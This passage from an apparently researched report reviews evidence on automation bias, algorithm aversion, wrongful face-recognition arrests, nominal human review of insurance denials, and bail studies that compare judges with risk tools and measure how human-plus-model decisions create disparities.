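In 38 of the 560 assessments, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold followed the software to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. So experts who crossed the threshold to agree with the software were wrong more often than right, even though estimates made with the software were closer to the truth on average.

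The 7 per cent understates the risk from any one wrong suggestion, because its denominator includes all the images where the software was right. However, some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the software. Nobody repeated the task without it, and pathologists disagree with one another a good deal on this task, and probably with their own earlier readings too.

Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by putting a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The software led experts to overturn 19 of their correct judgements with the countdown and 19 without it. The experts relied on the software more when hurried, and the increase was statistically significant. In the 19 cases with the countdown, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points in the cases without it, but there are too few cases to draw a firm conclusion from this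 difference.

On this view, good performance leads people to stop checking. If a system is right 99 times in 100, almost every check finds no error, and people learn this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. So when developers improve a model, people may supervise it less well.

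A large recent experiment did not find the effect, at least over a few minutes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse-gas emissions. The workers believed that an AI had taken the figures from company reports, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for the others, which made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. Checking three figures is much less experience than watching a system be right for a year, so the result is mainly evidence against the idea that first impressions determine how people treat later outputs.

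The same experiment also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Some workers could reject a figure with a click, while others also had to find and type in the right one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as evidence of automation bias, because people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when it took extra effort. That is accurate, but it leaves out that the workers who had to supply a figure also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, though it was about the same once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between workers. Because effort discourages both good and bad overrides, a benefit office that requires a written reason for each override but none for an acceptance should expect fewer of both.

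The largest differences in the experiment came from what the workers knew. They caught 82 per cent of the errors in which a figure had the wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those in which it came from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular rule, and only 21 per cent of workers accepted it. Carelessness does not explain this well, because the workers spent as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth did not improve accuracy.

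This mechanism probably matters most in public offices. A caseworker who sees only a score of 63 has no grounds for disagreeing with it, however sceptical she is, so it is wrong to describe her acceptance as "trust". Reviewers can also lose knowledge they once had. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it.

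The workers' attitudes to AI also had an effect. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of them a week earlier, and those who thought well of AI missed more of its errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct suggestions.

### Cadets, students and training

If over-reliance comes partly from ignorance, training should reduce it. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and had to identify it as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct.

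Across all the easier trials with algorithmic advice, the cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those rates are low partly because they include trials where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and background in AI.

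The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group switched significantly more for an algorithm than for a human analyst, although the difference was significant in the full public survey of 9,000 adults. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

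The evidence that West Point's training caused the difference is weaker. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the public identified 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets' better calibration did not extend to correct advice, which both groups failed to take in about 44 or 45 per cent of trials.

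Skitka tested training directly, in a second experiment with 144 students and the same flight task. Some worked alone and others in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The students also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check the aid | 3.31 |
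| Told about automation bias and how to avoid it | 2.59 |

Only the lesson on automation bias made a clear difference, and students who took it still followed more than two in six wrong instructions. Ordering students to check, reminding them on the screen, and adding a second crew member had no detectable effect. None of the measures, including the lesson, reduced errors of omission. These results are discouraging for organisations that respond to a bad decision by adding a warning box or a second signature.

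### A lead taken for an identification

In these experiments, people wrongly accept an answer to the question they are considering. Police have made a different mistake with face recognition. The software turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for photographs in a database, and returns the people who look most like the person in the picture. That person may not be in the database.

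Suppose a database holds a million faces, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in every 100,000. A search will then produce about ten innocent candidates. This software would be excellent by the standards of most tests, but even if it also finds the culprit, an officer who arrested one of the candidates at random would be wrong about ten times in eleven. The output is useful as a lead, a reason to look for alibis, phone records or a witness.

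In a well-known early case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after face recognition software matched a frame of a shop's security video to his driving-licence photograph. The *New York Times* reported that the document sent to detectives included a statement in capitals that it was not a positive identification. The detectives sought confirmation by showing a line-up of photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams, but she had seen only the same video, not the theft itself. Such a line-up adds little evidence, because the software has already selected someone who resembles the man in the video. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on face recognition alone.

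In a similar case, a Tennessee woman sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives for $10 million in September 2026. US marshals had arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million*). She spent about six months in jail. Her complaint alleges that the police treated a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*). No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

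In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss his suit against the detective. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, a defence that protects US officials from many lawsuits. The judge ruled on the law, and it is still only alleged that the detective relied on the match alone and that the department's policy allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. If both allegations are true, the detective broke a rule that already addressed the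 problem.

The most recent count, in CBS News' June 2026 *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, is over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. The real number is probably higher, since an arrest is counted only if someone discovers the mistake and makes it public, and a suspect without an alibi may plead guilty. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches the police ran and how many led to arrests.

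The Florida man called the software "error-prone," which also suggests the limits of this view, since a better matching system would have given detectives fewer innocent suspects. Still, in both the Detroit and Kentucky cases, ordinary police work could have cleared the man before his arrest, whatever the quality of the match.

### Review in name only

Sometimes the reviewer has no real opportunity to disagree with the output. In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at the US health insurer Cigna that compared each bill with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. The system passed mismatches to a company doctor, who could sign the refusals in batches without opening a patient's file. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about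 100 hours in total.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that the company had not given them the individual medical review it owed them. Cigna replied that the system simply matched codes and used no AI, and that it did not deny anyone care because it applied to inexpensive services patients had already received. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the suit and allowed the rest to proceed.

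In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in Minnesota over its nH Predict software. The software estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. The families allege that the company used these estimates to end payment against the advice of patients' own doctors, and that it pressed employees to follow the estimates. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff plan care and that coverage decisions follow the criteria of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people.

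The complaint also alleges an error rate of 90 per cent. This is the share of patients' appeals against refusals that succeeded, and according to the complaint only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Such a high success rate would be alarming, but it doesn't measure how often the software is wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. The company's policy documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether they did. This ruling and the one in the Cigna case decided only which claims could go forward, not whether the insurers had done what the patients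 allege.

If the allegations are true, Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse" fits better than "automation bias", because the fault would lie with managers who designed a review that could not work. A doctor who signs a refusal every 1.2 seconds has no time to form a view of the software, let alone trust it too much, so "automation bias" is the wrong term. Training the doctors to be more sceptical would not help unless they also had more time and the patients' files.

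### Do the findings apply to professionals?

Students playing a flight game for course credit and online workers paid a couple of pounds have little at stake. Doctors and pilots might reasonably be expected to trust the output less, because they know the work, have seen equipment fail, and answer for the result. Rosbach and colleagues found some support for this. Participants with more years of experience moved less towards the software's estimate. Other things being equal, those with over 15 years would have moved about a third less than beginners.

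However, experienced people can still trust automated output too much. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit alert falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs that would accompany a real fire. Nearly all of them still shut the engine down, though they said afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In radiology, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from software made doctors at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

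Holding people accountable may not make them use automation more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them formally accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Some pilots also remembered confirming signs that had not been there. If reviewers in other fields misremember in the same way, an office cannot learn how well they check by asking them.

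Such studies can show that trained people sometimes abandon a correct judgement, or ignore reliable evidence, because of a wrong output. But the rates they measure can't be used to predict how often this will happen in a particular hospital or court, where it could be more or less common. Experimenters plant many faults so that they have something to measure, and people may check less in a workplace where faults are rare. However, people at work also have colleagues, time to learn how a system behaves, and consequences to fear, all of which could make them check more. Records of real decisions by judges and caseworkers, which a later section examines, are better evidence of frequency.

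The recent experiments also did not measure errors of omission, which are the problems people miss when a system flags nothing. The pathologists, the online workers and the cadets all saw a suggestion whenever the software could mislead them. But a system that flags cases usually leaves most of them unflagged. At a threshold of 60, the invented benefit office leaves 9,200 of its 10,000 claims unflagged, including 150 with an overpayment, and its caseworkers may never open those files.

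## The view that overruling a sound model does more harm

An office that worries about caseworkers following its software too readily may encourage them to disagree with it. Some economists and psychologists expect this to cause more harm than it prevents. Even if a model is wrong fairly often, the judgement of the person who overrules it may be less accurate, less consistent and more prejudiced.

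In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasts, on matters such as students' grades and parole violations, and found that simple formulas outperformed experts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a later review of 136 studies, in which formulas outperformed experts by an average of 10 per cent.

Research on judges suggests where people lose accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe asylum courts where outcomes vary enormously from judge to judge, even though the courts assign cases at random. Some judges also seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming less likely to grant a request because they granted the previous one. In one experiment on bail, a two-factor rule best explained about three-quarters of the participants' decisions, although judges often say they weigh many factors.

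### Why people abandon a better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human forecast to a more accurate one from a formula. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies to find out what triggers it. In the first, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and estimated how well past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same estimates from the same eight facts about each student. Before the main task, some participants saw the model's results on 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Each then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own estimates or the model's for ten more students.

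People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model's results and the human's. The model did better in 83 per cent of these cases, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The pattern held when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

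The finding is narrower than its name suggests, because participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that others cite the 2015 paper as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general. In their own research, they found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement. Noticing errors does not always put people off either, since the students in the flight experiment knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed it.

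The participants also had to choose either the model or the human for every forecast that counted towards the bonus, whereas a caseworker can accept one score and reject the next. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly. An office that allows small corrections might therefore lose less accuracy than one that makes its staff choose between the software's forecasts and their own.

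### Bail decisions in New York

Bail decisions are a better test of this view than business-school forecasts. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on past cases from New York City and compared its choices with the judges'.

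The researchers had to deal with selective labels, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, which offered a partial solution because strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two judges hear 1,000 cases each. The lenient judge releases 900 people, and 135 of them fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 700, and 98 fail to return. The researchers can use the model to select the 200 people with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 900 and treat them as jailed. Because all 900 were in fact released, the researchers can count how many of the remaining 700 failed to return. If 70 did, the model's 200 extra detentions would have prevented 65 failures to return. The strict judge also jailed 200 more people than the lenient one, but prevented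 only 37 failures.

This comparison works only for making lenient judges stricter. Handing every decision to the model would also mean releasing people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers inferred how these people would have behaved from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, and for those defendants the researchers repeated the calculation under different assumptions about what the judges might have seen that was missing from the data.

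In the simulations, using the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. A court could not achieve both reductions in full, but using the model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

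According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges took their additional detainees from across the whole range of risk instead of jailing the riskiest of the remaining defendants.

The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. This model had learned the judges' habits, including the bad ones, but it applied them the same way every time. So at least part of the judges' disadvantage came from inconsistency.

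### What an override is worth

The New York judges never saw the model's predictions, so the study can't show what happens when a judge sees a score and departs from it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the US where judges receive a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges jailed 12 per cent of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended jailing.

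Counting the overrides that turned out badly is not enough to measure a judge's skill, because she may override the tool simply because she is more lenient than its designers. The invented benefit office shows how to separate leniency from skill. At a threshold of 60, its software flags 800 claims, of which 350 contain an overpayment. Suppose the caseworkers clear 500 of these claims and suspend the other 300, of which 150 contain an overpayment. They do better than picking 300 flagged claims at random, which would catch about 131 overpayments. But if the office had raised the threshold to 80 and suspended every flagged claim, it would also have suspended 300 claims and caught 200 overpayments. The caseworkers therefore stop payments to 50 more people with correct claims, and miss 50 more overpayments, than the higher threshold would have.

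Angelova and colleagues make the same comparison for each judge:

value of discretion = tool's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate − judge's misconduct rate

Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again, and both rates are shares of the people released. A judge scores zero if she ranks defendants exactly as the tool does, even if she prefers to release more of them, and below zero if she ranks them less accurately. The paper subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive number there is bad.

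The tool's rate again depends on people whom judges jailed. To estimate it, the researchers took all defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released. They extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group. Repeating this for different scores gave the tool's results at every level of leniency.

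By this measure, about 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. Discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The researchers also estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The claim about random choice is much less certain than the claim about the tool. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released missed court or were rearrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would be 14.7 per cent if the court released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been rearrested, so the judges were jailing people who were, on average, safer than those they released. But the 14.7 per cent estimate is uncertain by about two percentage points in either direction. If the true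 rate were 16.7 per cent, the rate among jailed defendants would be about 21 per cent, and the judges as a whole would have done better than chance.

Releasing everyone would also increase the number of incidents, even if the lower estimate is right. Misconduct would fall as a share of people released, but the number of cases would rise from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants because more people would be released.

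### What marked the better judges

About 10 per cent of the judges beat the tool. The estimates for individuals were too noisy to identify these judges with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had very probably done worse than the tool with all the others. The two groups overrode it about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not distinguish them. The only difference in background was that former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

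The groups differed in how they used facts the tool ignored. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong sign of risk. They were more willing than the better judges to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which do predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones also put more weight on race.

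Unrelated events also affected the weaker judges. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Among all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants, with no clear change for white defendants.

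Better prediction may not fully explain the better judges' results. They ordered supervision and treatment for drug or alcohol problems more often, while the weaker judges more often imposed monetary conditions. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, some of what looks like skill at picking defendants comes from helping them. That would still be a reason to keep these judges involved, but teaching the others to read reports more carefully would not produce the same benefit.

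The setting may also have made human judgement look worse than it would elsewhere. The judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. They had little chance to learn anything from the defendant that was not in the report.

Research on other occupations, which Angelova and colleagues summarise, mostly supports this view. Hiring managers who often made exceptions ended up with worse employees, and when doctors departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat, most of their departures had no measurable justification. However, doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

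### Is a biased algorithm easier to catch?

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that discrimination is easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. Those who oppose overruling sound models can use this argument to answer people who would rather face a prejudiced official than a prejudiced machine. A manager who rejects an applicant can invent a reason afterwards, or may not know the real one. Investigators can examine the label an algorithm learned to predict, its training data and the inputs it used. They can also change one fact about a person and run the case again, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model, which they can't do with a judge who remembers the first decision.

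A 2004 experiment shows how hard it is to identify the people who discriminate. Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented CVs, and those with names common among white Americans received about 50 per cent more calls than those with names common among Black Americans. This was good evidence that employers in general discriminated, but each employer received only a few CVs, so the experiment could not show which ones had done so. The bail study had a similar problem, since nearly 38,000 cases were not enough to rate individual judges reliably.

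Kleinberg and his co-authors say their claim holds only if rules require organisations to keep the data and design records and let investigators see them. Such access is still unusual, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the company behind COMPAS publishes little about how the tool works. Without access, outsiders must compare outputs, much as they do when people make the decisions. Inspecting the software also misses any discrimination that enters when people override it, unless the deployer records both the recommendation and the final decision.

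### Judges may have other aims

Critics reply that predicting misconduct is only part of a judge's job. A judge may knowingly release a risky defendant because he would lose his home if jailed. Counting that release as a mistake treats the judge's values as a lack of skill at predicting misconduct.

The bail studies largely answer this. Both research teams chose courts where the law lets judges consider only misconduct before trial. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains remained after they allowed for judges who might favour defendants with jobs or families. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with different kinds of misconduct and weighted offences by their cost to society, and the share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed at about 90 per cent. The result was similar when they counted only missed court appearances, so it doesn't depend on whom the police choose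 to arrest. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the tool, but the more accurate judges tended to be fairer, so the weaker judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, takes the objection most seriously, looking for decisions that no reasonable combination of aims and inside knowledge could explain. The method requires one assumption about what judges care about. For example, it could be that a judge may favour one race over another but treats a record of missed court dates only as evidence of risk.

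Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants and jails another group of the same race. Of those released, 45 per cent fail to appear. Nobody knows how the jailed group would have behaved, but other judges' decisions about similar people set an upper limit on its failure rate. If that limit is 30 per cent, she has released the riskier group, and under the assumption no aim of hers can justify that choice.

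Rambachan applied this test to New York cases from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes. These judges treated predictably safe and predictably risky defendants too much alike. The figure is a minimum that covers only mistakes provable under weak assumptions. A judge may avoid such mistakes and still be less accurate than a model, so the figure is consistent with the 90 per cent from the other city.

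Rambachan also estimated the effect of replacing the judges who made these mistakes with a model, using a measure that combined missed appearances with the number of people jailed. If the model took over only the decisions where the mistakes occurred, at the extremes of predicted risk, the results were never worse and in some cases up to 20 per cent better. If it took over all of those judges' decisions, the results could be up to 25 per cent worse, depending on how much weight the measure gave to missed appearances and to jailing. This is strong evidence for letting a model decide some cases, but not for letting it decide all of them.

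The choice of those weights is political. In Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil objects that people don't agree on who should be in jail, and says that "an algorithm is the opposite of a conversation". Her objection is stronger for sentencing than for bail, because judges may also consider what punishment the crime deserves and whether that punishment will deter others. A more accurate forecast of reoffending would therefore not necessarily produce a better sentence.

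### Full compliance and better tools

The simulated gains depend on the model's choices always taking effect. The New York study does not show what a court would gain by giving judges the predictions and leaving the decision to them. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city released most of the people their tool recommended jailing. In the one randomised field trial of a risk score in court, giving judges the Public Safety Assessment score had no measurable effect on their error rates.

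Supporters can answer that judges' failure to follow the recommendations is the harm they describe. But if a court made the recommendations binding, it would also prevent overrides by the judges who outperform the tool. The court couldn't easily exempt those judges, because the estimates for individual judges are uncertain. Limiting overrides in certain kinds of case, as Rambachan's results suggest, would be more practical than limiting them for certain judges.

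Critics also point out that courts do not use the model from the New York study. Most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, and evidence that machine learning predicts crime better is mixed. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both worked on the New York study, call algorithms fragile in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021).

Angelova and colleagues answer much of this objection, because they tested the simple points system that the city's judges saw and found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it. Replacing it with a more sophisticated model like the one from New York raised that share to 95 per cent and reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points.

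A court needs a tool that works on its own defendants. The city had developed its tool locally, tested it on people its own courts had released, and updated it several times. A court that buys a tool built on another state's records can't assume that the tool will suit its defendants as well. It could check with the same method if it assigns cases more or less at random and keeps records of the scores, the decisions and what the released defendants went on to do.

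## The view that harm comes from the combination

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better with it than without it. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. A court can test its risk tool on released defendants and separately measure how well its judges predict without the tool, but still not know what will happen once the judges see the scores. A tool that predicts better than every judge in the court will change nothing if they ignore it, and may do damage if they follow it only for some defendants.

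People who hold the fourth view think that much of the harm comes from the interaction between the system's output and the human decision-maker. If they are right, testing the software and the staff separately will understate the harm and sometimes miss it altogether.

### Two faults in one benefit office

Suppose a benefit office serves two groups, A and B, each with 9,800 honest claimants. The model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claimants in group A and 10 per cent in group B. Reviewers then clear 80 per cent of the wrongly flagged claimants in group A but only 60 per cent in group B. Everyone they do not clear receives a wrongful finding of overpayment.

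| What differs between the groups | Wrong flags, A | Wrong flags, B | Wrongful findings, A | Wrongful findings, B | Excess in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 490 | 490 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Only the model's flags | 490 | 980 | 98 | 196 | 98 |
| Only the review | 490 | 490 | 98 | 196 | 98 |
| Both | 490 | 980 | 98 | 392 | 294 |

The model's fault alone produces 98 excess wrongful findings in group B, and so does the reviewers' fault alone. Together they produce 294, so 98 occur only when both faults are present. The model would not have flagged these 98 people at group A's rate, and the reviewers would have cleared them at group A's rate.

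An auditor who examines only the model, and assumes that review works equally well for everyone, will predict an excess of 98. A second auditor who examines only the reviewers will predict the same. Adding their results gives 196, which is a third too low. If the office accepts up to twice the error rate in one group, both the model (10 per cent against 5) and the review (40 per cent of wrong flags left standing against 20) would pass, even though honest claimants in group B are four times as likely to end up with a wrongful finding.

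Fixing either the model or the review would remove 196 of the 294 excess findings. The developer could therefore truthfully say that better reviewers would have prevented two-thirds of the excess, and the head of the review team could say the same about a better model.

If reviewers behave the same way whatever the model shows them, the combined effect is only multiplication, as in the earlier payroll example, and an office could have predicted 392 exactly by multiplying its two test results. Several experiments suggest that reviewers' behaviour changes with what the model shows them.

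### Following the output for some people only

Selective adherence means following an output for some groups of people and overriding it for others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made decisions about schoolteachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

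In the first study, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

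So a prediction that is equally accurate for both groups can still lead to more minority teachers losing their jobs, and no test of the algorithm would reveal this. The experiment is evidence against the hope that people will decide impartially if they are given an impartial score, but it gives no reason to think that software is worse than other advice in this respect.

A third study, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, did not find selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the national scandal over childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it. Civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways, or the effect in the second study may be less robust than it looked.

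Another Dutch experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, gave police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and adding an explanation made no difference to their trust. Officers who judge recommendations this way will reject faulty ones that seem absurd given their experience, but also sound ones that contradict their prejudices.

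Human review therefore gives less protection when the reviewer and the software make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 people and reviewers usually catch 80 per cent of errors. About 20 errors will get through if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, but nearly all 100 could if they coincide. There is reason to expect some overlap, because developers often train models on the past decisions of the same office, or of people much like its staff. The British medical school that built its admissions program from its own selectors' choices would have gained little by asking those selectors to check the results.

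### Checking least where the output is worst

In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested a question close to whether reviewers at least catch the worst errors. In their online experiment, 292 participants did a prediction task, each choosing between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some could then adjust the recommendation, and others had to accept it unchanged.

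People chose the algorithm more often when they could adjust its recommendation, which agrees with the work on algorithm aversion described earlier. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and their involvement made the resulting decisions less accurate.

An average rate of correction can hide this pattern. Suppose a system makes 80 small errors and 20 large ones, and reviewers correct half of the small errors but only a tenth of the large ones. Their overall correction rate is 42%. A manager who assumes this rate applies to both kinds of error will expect them to have corrected about eight of the large ones, but they corrected two.

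One possible explanation is that a case that is hard for the algorithm is often hard for the person too, so she has no better estimate of her own. Reviewers with separate information may do better. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's result alongside a study of a child-welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

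### How the same score affects estimates for Black and white defendants

People can introduce a racial difference when they use a score that does not take race into account. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers in the United States to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each worker read short profiles of 25 real defendants and answered on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. A randomly chosen group also saw a model's estimate. The model used a defendant's age, type of offence and criminal record, while the profile also gave race and gender.

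The researchers measured the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

If people who don't see the score estimate 30 per cent, the score is 50, and people who see it estimate 40, the score's influence is 0.5. An influence of zero would mean that people ignored the score, and an influence of one would mean that they adopted it completely.

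When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. So people were about equally willing to lower their estimates for both groups, but more willing to raise them for Black defendants. The abstract is a little broader, since it refers to higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

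The difference in influence was statistically significant but very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.25. The practical gap was small. Where the score was higher, seeing it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. That difference was significant when the researchers treated every prediction separately, but not quite significant when they compared averages for each defendant.

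Participants estimated a higher risk than the score in 30 per cent of cases for Black defendants and a lower risk in 29 per cent. For white defendants, the figures were 22 and 37 per cent. Race itself had no significant association with these departures once the analysis included the defendant's record. Participants tended to add risk for previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and Black defendants had more of these on average. The score already accounted for these, so participants were counting them twice, which someone with no prejudice could also do.

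Removing the score would not have helped Black or white defendants. For both groups, showing it to participants closed about 59 per cent of the gap in accuracy between unaided people and the model. Participants wrongly rated defendants as high risk in 17.7 per cent of cases without the score and 14.8 per cent with it, while the model alone did so in 10.1 per cent. However, combining people with the model added a racial difference that the model's own estimates did not account for.

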